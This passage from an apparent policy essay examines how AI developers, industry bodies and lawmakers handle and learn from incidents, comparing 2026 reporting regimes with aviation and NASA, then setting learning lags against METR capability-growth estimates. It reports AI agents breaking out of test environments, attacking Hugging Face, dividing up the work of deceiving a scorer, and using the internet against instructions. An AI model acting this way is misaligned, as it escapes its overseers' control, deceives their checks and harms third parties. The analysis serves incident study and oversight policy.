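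Irregular's account could also mislead by describing the public disclosures as one underlying issue from a single scenario, when Anthropic had reported three incidents in three different scenarios. "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident," a critic told The Record. A reader who comes away thinking the problem was an unlucky company name will check names more carefully, which Irregular rightly recommends. But the model that published a malicious package did so without confusing two companies of the same name, so checking names would not have prevented that attack.

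#### Different names for the same event

Developers have not agreed on what to call these events either. Google said that Gemini's break-ins were not misalignment, Anthropic came to see misalignment in its own models' break-ins, and Irregular described an evaluation-environment issue. The label partly determines who investigates and whether anyone outside hears about the event. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) counts events that could have caused harm as incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, calls an event an incident only if it caused harm, and otherwise a hazard. A test with an unused open route to the internet is therefore an incident under the first definition but at most a hazard under the second. Combining records based on both definitions would give a meaningless total.

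### Databases, the Forum and OpenAI's reports

McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018 because companies kept repeating each other's mistakes. He writes that, eight years later, companies and governments have not contributed their own records as he had hoped. In 2024, CSET's *Explainer for "An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting"* described such databases as relying mainly on citizen reports, volunteer data entry and irregular donations.

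Database entries based on press reports can mislead. AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* page dates the Meta incident to 5 August, the day it was disclosed, although the break-in must have happened earlier. A researcher who used that date might conclude that Meta had ignored the warnings of July. The OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), an entry in a monitor that collects news reports and summarises them with AI, combines the cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta into one. Both approaches are defensible, but the databases are better at showing that a type of failure exists than at helping someone prevent it, because these entries do not include the settings, prompts or logs an engineer would need to check a similar system.

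The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, offers companies a confidential alternative. Its member firms signed an agreement in March 2025 to share safety information, and the pilot included Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All four developers in the table above were therefore taking part before their models broke out of Irregular's tests. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes the legal and technical arrangements it built to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law. Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as designing tests or fixing vulnerabilities.

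The agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats from people who want to steal or manipulate them, and dangerous capabilities, including autonomy and hacking. The first two categories are about protecting the model. An agent that breaks out of a badly configured test fits best under capabilities, but the useful lesson may be about the configuration, which does not clearly fit any of the three categories. Irregular was not among the companies in the pilot, though it had the facts the others needed.

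The Forum reports that its first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms, but gives no examples. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear exactly how companies used the agreement. In their accounts of late July, Anthropic credits OpenAI's public blog post for prompting its search, and OpenAI credits a warning from Irregular, a contractor. Neither company mentions the Forum, though members may have exchanged more in private.

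OpenAI started its own channel on 16 September. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out how the company will investigate and disclose such behaviour, and OpenAI also published six reports. Any employee may flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams then decide what to publish. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a little more investigation within 12, but has no fixed timetable for complex ones.

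OpenAI acknowledged in The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) that the Hugging Face breach would have been a complex case. So the deadlines apply to the incidents that are easiest to explain, while OpenAI may take as long as it thinks it needs on the most serious ones. Complex cases take longer to understand, and Anthropic's July account shows the drawback of hurrying. OpenAI could still publish a brief warning by a fixed date and the explanation later.

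The first reports show how long even minor lessons can remain inside a company. In October 2025, a model that OpenAI was testing could not find a source it needed, so it uploaded a file to a public hosting service and tried to cite that file. In April 2026, agents that were supposed to use only local files put some on the public internet to share them with each other. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes both cases, which became public 11 and five months after they happened. Neither did obvious damage, but knowing about them would have warned other developers that agents use the internet as a workaround when a task gets difficult.

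The framework makes it easier for staff to raise cases like the German wiki, which OpenAI had left out because it wasn't a security breach, but the company still decides whether to publish them. OpenAI wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators, and cautions that its reports describe single instances and don't show how often they occur. Anthropic is also setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour. If the two companies used the same fields in their reports, readers could at least compare the reports.

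### What the law requires

Reporting laws could overcome a company's reluctance, but most existing ones would have missed the incidents of 2026. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which Arnold and Llerena found all three define identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

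The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, even if this causes no harm. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the Hugging Face breach might meet some of these conditions, but they doubted that it met them all. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability, not deception, which strengthened the case for reporting the breach. The condition on catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet, because nobody had been hurt and the financial damage was limited.

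The investigation published in August strengthened the evidence of deception, because it found that agents had divided up the work of deceiving a scorer. GovAI reports that California officials nevertheless said the breach did not meet the state's threshold. Arnold and Llerena's criticism of the law's design seems right. A developer only has to tell anyone once it knows whether a model was deceptive and how much risk that implies, but often only an investigation could establish this.

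The table compares the state laws with the EU's rules and the new federal measures.

| Measure | Reporting threshold | Training and testing | Duty to investigate | Duty to share lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Actual harm, or deception that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe | Deception counts unless the test was designed to provoke it | Reports need little more than a date and a brief summary | No routine sharing with other developers |
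| New York's RAISE Act | Same definition | Same definition | Similarly brief reports | No routine sharing with other developers |
| EU rules | Only the most serious cases | Uncertain, though OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach | No independent investigation required | No routine sharing with other developers |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's controls, with a separate category for near misses | Main focus | Root-cause analysis recommended | Voluntary channels to the three agencies |
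| White House task force's demand | Incidents involving a developer's models | Incidents in testing prompted it | Developers must remedy harm quickly | Disclosure to federal officials, under a process still being designed in October |

New York's law does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's April 2026 summary, so it could not have applied to any of these incidents. The laws also do little to get information beyond the agency that receives it. Some states restrict what their agencies may share from developers' assessments of internal use. Arnold and Llerena find this confusing, because those assessments are among the most likely sources of a warning that matters to national security. The EU's AI Act allows European authorities to exchange confidential information with other countries under agreements. That could help governments, but it wouldn't by itself get lessons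 to engineers at competing companies.

In October, after Anthropic disclosed the false police tip and the visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting a few days later, the group put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a process for this. Hoefer wrote on 3 November that the government was still setting up the system. The requirement to disclose "immediately" will be hard to apply until developers know which events count, whom to tell and when the duty begins. Anthropic found the false police tip 72 days after Claude sent it, so a duty that begins at discovery would not have prevented most of the delay.

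On 16 October the US standards institute NIST, together with the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, published practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. The practices are voluntary, but they fit the events of 2026 better than the state laws do. They centre on what the agencies call a "super intelligence control incident". According to Hoefer, this occurs when an agent breaches its operator's limits by doing something significant that nobody told it to do. The definition includes events that harm nobody outside the company, but excludes those caused primarily by a hostile outsider's instructions.

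The break-out before the Hugging Face attack clearly fits this definition. Irregular's tests are harder to classify, because the models did not have to defeat a barrier to reach the internet and their instructions set no clear scope. One could argue either that the models compromised a control or that they used a connection they found open. But the separate category for near misses would cover much of what is in dispute. An open connection in a test that should be sealed creates a foreseeable risk of an incident even before a model uses it, so the agencies would want to hear about it.

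The agencies also ask developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what agents did, find the root cause and strengthen controls before they restart. This would have helped at OpenAI in early July, when the company restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. However, the practices are voluntary, and reports go to the agencies, so other companies benefit only if the agencies pass something on.

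### GovAI's proposals and the objections to them

GovAI's brief of September, by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations to lawmakers:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions.
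5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Try out *safe harbours*, which protect companies from some legal consequences, to encourage early and candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and ensure that lessons are shared across the industry.

Several of these recommendations address problems that arose in July. With better attribution, Hugging Face could have learned whose agents were attacking it. Instead, OpenAI discovered the connection a week after the intrusion ended. A rule about preserving data would have applied when OpenAI's responders wiped the agents' first message board during a repair. The third and seventh recommendations would fill gaps in the EU's rules, since GovAI notes that OpenAI told European authorities about the breach but did not have to bring in outside investigators there.

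The Frontier Model Forum opposes broad mandatory reporting. It argues that companies would interpret a broad or vague definition of what must be reported in different ways, and that officials would receive so many reports that they would miss the important ones. It prefers voluntary channels for near misses. It also warns that companies will share less if sharing information in confidence can trigger a legal duty to report. The Forum represents companies that would have to comply, so its preference is unsurprising, but its concern about the number of reports is reasonable. If every failed attempt to bypass a guardrail counted as a near miss, developers might have tens of thousands to report.

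Lawmakers could handle much of that volume by asking for reports on causes instead of individual runs. One report could have covered every break-out through Irregular's open connection, with a count and a description of how models used it. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest regular reports that are anonymous and aggregated, with faster notice for the few events that need an urgent response. If a quick report would interfere with repairs, a company could send a simple notice first and the details later. This also answers the Forum's objection that short deadlines lead to premature explanations.

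Cost is harder to dismiss, because protected logs and independent investigations are expensive. Eurasia Review points out that a standard only the largest laboratories can meet would make it harder for small teams to find and share dangerous failures. It suggests common templates and shared testing facilities. Part of the cost would also be lower for smaller developers, since a research group that runs a few dozen tests has fewer transcripts to search than Anthropic.

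McGregor worries about political resistance from powerful companies, because reports about harm can expose them to lawsuits. He recommends that governments begin with AI security incidents, since they have long experience of collecting reports about security flaws and most people see those reports as serving everyone. Governments could then widen the scope once they have the staff and expertise. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June, takes a similar approach, with shared definitions and reporting that is voluntary at first. The break-ins of 2026 would qualify as security incidents under almost any definition, but the false police tip might not, because Claude used a public form in the ordinary way.

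A safe harbour could ease the fear of lawsuits, but its terms would matter. If it protected everything in a report, a company could escape responsibility by reporting an incident first, but protection that a court could easily set aside would not persuade the company's lawyers. GovAI proposes a pilot, which seems the right scale given the uncertainty.

Even under all seven recommendations, a developer could receive a clear account of another company's failure and do nothing with it. GovAI would require follow-up at the company that had the incident, but would only require information to be shared with other developers. In July, Anthropic encouraged other developers to search their own records as it had done, but they had no obligation to do so or to publish what they found. Regulators could also require each developer to state, by a set date, whether it has checked for the same fault.

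## How fast other industries have learned from accidents

Airlines, chemical plants and space agencies have investigated their failures for decades, and researchers have tried to measure how much they learned. Accidents at US airlines became much rarer in the second half of the twentieth century, though the decline was slow and some airlines improved far less than others. Researchers have found that ordinary companies lose lessons at almost every step between an incident report and a safer workplace.

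### Where companies lose lessons

Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot (2013), in *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents*, divided the process of learning from an incident into 11 steps. They asked Dutch safety professionals whether their company had a formal process for each step and how well it worked in practice. The analysis covers 303 people in seven sectors, including chemicals, construction and transport. Asked to pick the worst bottleneck, 20% of respondents chose the last step, evaluating whether the actions had worked, and 19% chose the first, reporting the incident.

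Drupsteen and Peter Hasle then held focus groups in seven organisations, mostly chemical companies, to find out why lessons are lost. The study is part of Drupsteen's doctoral thesis, *Improving organisational safety through better learning from incidents and accidents* (Drupsteen-Sint, 2014). The table combines the survey and focus group results.

| Stage | Survey: formal process exists | Survey: works well in practice | Focus groups that described a bottleneck |
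|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and investigating | 85% | 65% | 5 of 7 for reporting, 4 of 7 for investigating |
| Planning actions | 70% | 60% | 6 of 7 |
| Carrying out actions | 59% | 51% | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluating the result | 53% | 38% | Not discussed |

Drupsteen and colleagues multiplied the four percentages for how well the stages worked and concluded that companies use less than 10% of their potential to learn. That figure is unreliable because the percentages are shares of respondents, not of lessons, and multiplying them assumes that a company good at one stage is no more likely than others to be good at the next. If the same companies did well at every stage, up to 38% of respondents could have been satisfied with the whole process. The finding that companies follow up less well than they investigate is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the multiplication.

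Large companies did no better than small ones in the survey. This is some evidence against the idea that companies lose lessons because they have too few people, though large companies presumably also have more incidents to deal with.

The focus groups give a better idea of what goes wrong. At one chemical company, a campaign to encourage reporting brought in more reports than the safety manager could keep up with. He scanned only the titles, and passed over an incident with an ordinary title that should have been investigated. AI developers have a similar problem with flagged transcripts. Staff at the same company analysed another incident and planned what to do about it, but nobody felt responsible for the work and there was too little money. A similar incident happened before they had finished.

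Elsewhere, people had reasons not to report at all. Workers at an industrial contractor worried that reporting would take time they couldn't justify to their client and spoil the company's low accident rate. At another company, operators were so good at correcting dangerous situations that many near misses went unrecorded. A third company told its staff to report as much as possible while also aiming for zero incidents, which confused some of them.

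Participants often blamed a lack of time. Drupsteen and Hasle, following the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, point out that a lack of time often results from managers' decisions about priorities. This supports the objection that companies could remove part of the bottleneck if they chose to.

Evaluation is the hardest stage to judge from these studies. None of the focus groups discussed it, perhaps because so many of their problems arose in earlier stages. Drupsteen and colleagues also examined three further companies through documents and interviews, where evaluations usually checked only whether someone had carried out the planned action. The researchers found no case where anyone had assessed whether the action prevented further incidents. A company can't know its learning lag if it never establishes that a safeguard works.

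### Learning curves and rare accidents

A *learning curve* describes how performance improves with experience. Researchers first studied it in manufacturing, where the cost of making each unit tends to fall in a regular way as a company makes more of them. If *x* is the number of units made so far and *y* is the cost of the next one, then

*y* = *a* × *x*^(−*b*),

where *a* is the cost of the first unit and *b* measures how fast the company learns. Every doubling of experience multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). If *b* is 0.32, for example, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20%.

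To apply the curve to safety, researchers can replace cost with an accident rate and units with flights or launches. The horizontal axis then measures experience rather than time, so an organisation that operates more often can move along the curve faster if it learns as much from each operation.

Such a curve is hard to estimate from accidents because there are so few of them. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) reports that the nine largest US airlines averaged 3.1 accidents and 18 serious incidents a year between 1986 and 1996. An airline with a true average of three accidents a year will, by luck alone, have one or none in about one year in five, and its managers may believe that a new safety programme has worked.

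Suppose the airline really halves its accident rate. A statistician would need roughly 15 years of records from before the change and 15 from after it to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the improvement from luck at the usual 5% significance level. If the airline instead counted serious incidents, of which it has 18 a year, about two and a half years of records before and after would be enough. This is a strong argument for collecting reports of less severe events, but it holds only if people's willingness to report them stays about the same.

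### What US airlines learned

Haunschild and Sullivan reproduce accident rates for 12 US airlines, 11 of which have figures for both the late 1950s and the early 1980s. The table shows five of them. The halving times are rough estimates based on the first and last periods, which are about 25 years apart.

| Airline | Accidents per million departures, 1957–60 | 1966–70 | 1981–86 | Approximate halving time |
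|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | 95.5 | 17.7 | 3.3 | 5 years |
| American | 24.8 | 7.7 | 3.8 | 9 years |
| Delta | 10.9 | 11.2 | 1.6 | 9 years |
| United | 11.5 | 12.6 | 4.5 | 18 years |
| Continental | 13.2 | 7.3 | 7.8 | 33 years |

The median halving time for the 11 airlines is about nine years. Delta made almost no progress until the mid-1970s and then improved quickly, so a steady curve fits its history poorly. The halving times also reflect everything that made flying safer over the period, including better aircraft and stricter regulation, so they are best read as a measure of how fast the whole system improved rather than of learning alone.

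To isolate learning, Haunschild and Sullivan studied accidents and incidents at US airlines between 1983 and 1997. They wanted to know whether an airline learns more when its past events have similar causes or different ones. They sorted the causes into 23 types, such as pilot error and maintenance error, and measured variety as

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of causes of type *i*. An airline whose events all have the same type of cause scores zero, and one with four types in equal shares scores about 1.39. The analysis includes 1,781 yearly observations of airlines that had had at least one event in the previous three years, and allows for differences such as size, age and profits.

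Airlines whose past accidents and incidents had more varied causes had fewer later on. An increase of one standard deviation in variety across events was associated with 1.66 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, against an average of 4.07. Having about five more past events was associated with a rate only 0.2 lower, and this effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for variety across events. The two effects are hard to separate completely because airlines with more events also tend to have more varied ones.

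An airline executive gave the researchers an example of how variety among accidents can help a company learn. Within a year, one of the airline's pilots took off without de-icing the plane, and a maintenance crew forgot to replace covers on the engines, which then lost their oil in flight. Because the accidents looked so different, the company searched for something they had in common rather than only disciplining the pilot and the mechanics. It found that its emphasis on leaving on time had put everyone in a hurry. This is double-loop learning, and it could prevent accidents unlike either of these.

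Blaming the person closest to an accident can end the search for causes too early. Kroll and colleagues describe the fatal Uber crash of 2018, in which a self-driving car failed to recognise a person with a bicycle. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the driver was only one part of a system that had failed. An AI developer can make a similar mistake if it blames a break-out on whoever misconfigured a test and looks no further.

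The largest carriers showed no benefit from the variety of their own past events, but their rates fell as the industry gained experience. This is weak evidence that they learned from other airlines, because the researchers measured industry experience by the miles all airlines had flown, which also rose as aircraft and regulation improved.

Even two companies that fly the same aircraft can fail to share a lesson. Investigators of the Air France Concorde crash in 2000 found that British Airways had recommended changes to the plane's water deflector in 1995, but Air France had not made them. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a set of European safety guidelines, lists poor learning from outsiders among the symptoms of a failure to learn.

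Aviation has institutions that deal with some of these problems. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents independently of the airlines and their regulator. Since 1976, pilots and other staff have also been able to report safety problems confidentially to a system run by NASA, which reduces the fear of consequences that discouraged workers in the Dutch companies. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents in complex systems, suggested that the efficient spread of information about errors may help explain why airlines have relatively few serious accidents. His explanation is plausible, but we can't tell from accident rates how much confidential reporting or independent investigation contributed, what share of the Board's recommendations airlines adopted, or how long that took.

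### Remembering and forgetting

An organisation can also lose what it has learned. Haunschild and Sullivan compared models that used an airline's events from the previous year, the previous three years, or the whole period since 1983. The three-year model fitted best, especially when events were weighted 1, 2/3 and 1/3 from the most recent year to the oldest. This suggests that recent accidents affect an airline more than old ones. But the main results changed little between models, so three years is not a precise measure of how long airlines retain lessons.

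Rocket launches seem to offer a clearer test, because a failed launch is hard to hide. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to learn?*, studied orbital launches from 1957 to 2004 and found that organisations learned more from failures than from successes. According to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), they also found that knowledge gained from success faded faster. This suggests that an AI company would remember a serious breach longer than it would remember the routines that kept earlier tests safe.

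*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* gives reason to doubt such results. It applies the standard statistical approach to simulated data in which nobody learns, and still finds strong learning effects. Applying improved methods to data on liver transplants, the paper finds no direct evidence of learning from failure.

Chance alone can make organisations seem to learn more from failure than from success. Suppose that many rocket makers launch twice each, and that a coin toss decides every launch. The failure rate falls from 100% to 50% among makers whose first launch failed, and rises from zero to 50% among those whose first launch succeeded. A researcher who compares each maker with its own past will think that the first group learned from failure and that success made the second group careless. This is the same pattern that Madsen and Desai report for real launches. Real organisations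 may still learn more from failure, but we can't tell how much from the launch study. The airline study could have a similar weakness, since it also uses a company's past accidents to predict its later ones.

#### Challenger and Columbia

NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 because hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. NASA acted on that technical lesson and redesigned the joint. It lost Columbia in 2003 for a different technical reason, because a piece of foam from the fuel tank had damaged the shuttle's wing during launch.

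The organisational lesson was harder to keep. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for what happened before Challenger. As Kroll and colleagues explain, people come to accept a fault as normal when it has no immediate visible consequences. The booster seals had been damaged on earlier flights that returned safely. Foam had likewise struck the shuttle on many flights before Columbia's last, and each safe landing made the problem seem more acceptable. In an editorial, Carroll and Fahlbruch (2011) described Columbia's causes as "reminiscent of the Challenger disaster".

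*Making the Most of Failure*, published by strategy+business, reports that after the Columbia accident a special commission went through 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews within months. The Challenger accident had also led to a thorough public inquiry. Investigators can identify an organisational fault correctly and still have little influence over how managers behave 17 years later, when many of the people involved have left and the schedule is tight again.

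A long run of successes makes this worse. In one of the Dutch focus groups, employees of a chemical company said they had become less motivated to act on lessons because they had so few serious incidents. Kroll and colleagues contrast this with organisations that stay safe in dangerous work by paying attention to small irregularities, even when nothing bad has happened.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

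AI developers have some advantages over airlines. A developer can change a model on its own servers for every user within hours, whereas an airline that needs to replace a part has to take each aircraft out of service. Anthropic could also re-run parts of its July incidents, while crash investigators have to reconstruct a flight from wreckage and recorders.

AI developers can also collect data much faster than airlines. In two evaluations, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape or tamper with its environment in 1.5% of runs. Detecting a halving of that rate would take about 3,000 runs before a change and 3,000 after it, by the same statistical standard that required about 15 years of airline records before and after a change. A large developer could probably complete the runs in days. The result would apply only to behaviour that the evaluations provoke, but it would let developers check whether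 a safeguard works, which the Dutch companies rarely did.

Being able to install a fix quickly doesn't speed up the work that comes before it. Wikimedia can also change its software within hours, yet Pope and Sillito found that its completed repairs after incidents had typically been open for more than two months. Hiring may not shorten the wait as much as managers hope. Kroll and colleagues cite a classic software engineering finding that adding programmers to a project often slows it down, because more people have to coordinate their work.

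Fast changes can also spread a mistake. Kroll and colleagues cite a widely used security tool whose faulty update stopped computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets. An airline that modifies its aircraft one at a time may notice a bad repair before repeating it on the whole fleet. A developer could get some of this protection by installing a change on a small share of its systems first, though the rest would keep the original fault for longer.

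Aircraft designs change slowly, and airlines fly the same type for decades, so a lesson about that type stays useful. When one airline finds a fault, every other airline flying that type has a reason to inspect its own planes. AI developers release new models every few months, and evidence about an old model may not apply to its successor. Boeing wrongly relied on evidence from an earlier design when it told regulators that a subsystem's good performance in a military tanker was enough to show it was safe. The version in the 737 MAX had important differences that pilots didn't know about. An AI developer that relies on last year's safety tests for a more capable model takes a similar risk.

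Some parts of AI development differ less between companies than the models do. Four developers had incidents in test environments built by Irregular, so one supplier's mistake affected all of them. Sharing a supplier also meant that a single company could warn everyone involved. Common tools would make lessons easier to transfer, but they would also cause some failures to occur at several companies.

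The greatest disadvantage for AI may be the lack of an outside authority that routinely stops unsafe systems. After the 737 MAX crashes, regulators grounded the whole fleet for well over a year and decided when airlines could fly the planes again. In the incidents of 2026, AI developers largely decided for themselves when to stop and when to restart. OpenAI judged its own repairs before it resumed training in October, although it was losing research time during the pause.

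Kroll and colleagues would caution against giving these differences too much weight. They argue that established knowledge about safety still applies to AI, however new it is, because rushed work, bad incentives and poor communication cause disasters whatever the technology. OpenAI's restart of 7 July supports their argument, because knowledge of the problem was split among colleagues, much as knowledge of Challenger's risks was scattered across teams at NASA and its contractors.

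The comparison is weaker for the behaviour of the models themselves because an AI agent, unlike a redesigned booster joint, can search for a way around a repair. OpenAI's agents soon found another way onto the internet after the repairs of early July. A lesson about one particular route may therefore go out of date much sooner than a lesson about an aircraft part.

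## Comparing the speed of learning with the speed of capability growth

While a company investigates an incident and builds a safeguard, its researchers usually keep training models. The finished safeguard may therefore have to contain a more capable model than the one that caused the incident. Two simple calculations, meant as illustrations rather than forecasts, help show when this becomes a problem.

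### How much models improve during a delay

Suppose a measure of capability doubles every *D* days and the learning lag is *L* days. During the lag, the measure grows by a factor of

2^(*L*/*D*).

The measure doubles during a lag as long as the doubling time and grows eightfold during a lag three times that long. The table applies the formula to three delays from 2026 and to a lag of one year. The three doubling times come from readings of METR's tests of AI agents.

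| Delay | Length | Growth if *D* = 213 days | If *D* = 122 days | If *D* = 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach: first internal sighting to shutdown | 55 days | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Medicare portal: access to notification | 84 days | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Forbidden internet access at OpenAI: first sighting to offline training | About 128 days | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Invented example | 365 days | 3.3 | 8 | 17 |

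The 55-day and 84-day periods each cover only part of a full learning lag. When OpenAI shut down its evaluations in July, it had stopped the agents but had not fixed the cause. The Medicare delay ended with an email telling the agency about the hole. The 128-day period comes closer to a full lag because it ends with a redesigned training environment.

Over two or three months, the growth is modest at any of these speeds. Engineers can build a safeguard with enough margin for a model that scores up to twice as high, but not easily for one that scores eight or 17 times as high. At Wikimedia, a quarter of the completed repairs after incidents had been open for at least 447 days. In 447 days, a measure that doubles every 122 days would grow about 13-fold. A few very slow repairs could therefore matter more than the typical one.

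### METR's time horizon

The measure behind these doubling times is the *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability. METR pays software, machine learning and security specialists to do most of its tasks and records how long they take. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes an expert *t* hours is

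1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *k* is 1, an agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, half of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task an agent can do, not how long it can work alone. Agents usually finish much faster than people. The specialists are new to each task, as a freelancer would be, so someone who already knew the project might need far less than two hours.

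METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on those results, estimated roughly tenfold growth a year, or a doubling every 110 days, and predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing. The four-month figure (122 days) appears in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

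METR then began to run out of hard tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, that interval covers more than 14 months of progress. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes David Rein of METR, who wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people that long, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

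*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November, uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. Designing a good test is part of learning from an incident, so models may be improving faster at the skills that lead to break-ins than at some of the skills people need to prevent the next one.

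#### How far to trust the doubling time

The calculation uses only METR's doubling time, which is more reliable than its estimates for individual models. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. If the 122-day doubling time is off by 10% in either direction, horizons still grow by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.7 over 84 days, and about 6.6 to 10 over a year. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, in which case the true doubling time could be different.

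It is less clear what a doubling of the time horizon means. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does. A higher score is decent evidence that one model is better than another, but a model with eight times the horizon isn't necessarily eight times as capable.

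METR's tasks also differ from real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI in their own research. After adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools, Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The forecasts are for tasks 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, none met the standard it sets for an employee.

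Naam also argues that real progress is much slower than the forecasts, at least for tasks on which models succeed 80% of the time. At lower success rates, OpenAI's figures look closer to METR's trend. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% between March and October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If success falls with task length along a curve like METR's, the horizon doubled every two and a half to five months. The estimate is crude because researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave to agents.

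For incidents, the lower success rates may matter more. A researcher who hands work to an agent wants it to succeed nearly every time, but an agent trying to break out needs to succeed only once. If it has a 5% chance of getting through a barrier, a hundred independent attempts have a 99% chance of at least one success. METR's tests may even understate this danger. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but none of METR's tasks involves other agents, which is one reason Witkin criticises the tasks as unrealistic in *Against the METR graph*.

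#### If progress speeds up

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They found that the scores of Anthropic's models on an index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR thinks AI caused most of the acceleration, and did not see significant bottlenecks to further progress.

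When the doubling time shrinks by a factor of 1.9, a company has to shrink its learning lag by the same factor to keep up as well as it did before. A response that used to take 84 days would have to take about 44. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, from 80,000 Hours, describes how this process could keep speeding up, because a better model helps to build its successor sooner, and each generation leaves less time to check that the last one is safe.

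Outsiders can't verify much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, but this doesn't rule out other kinds of spending. The index also measures performance on well-specified tests, so it shares some of the time horizon's weaknesses.

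### A backlog of incidents

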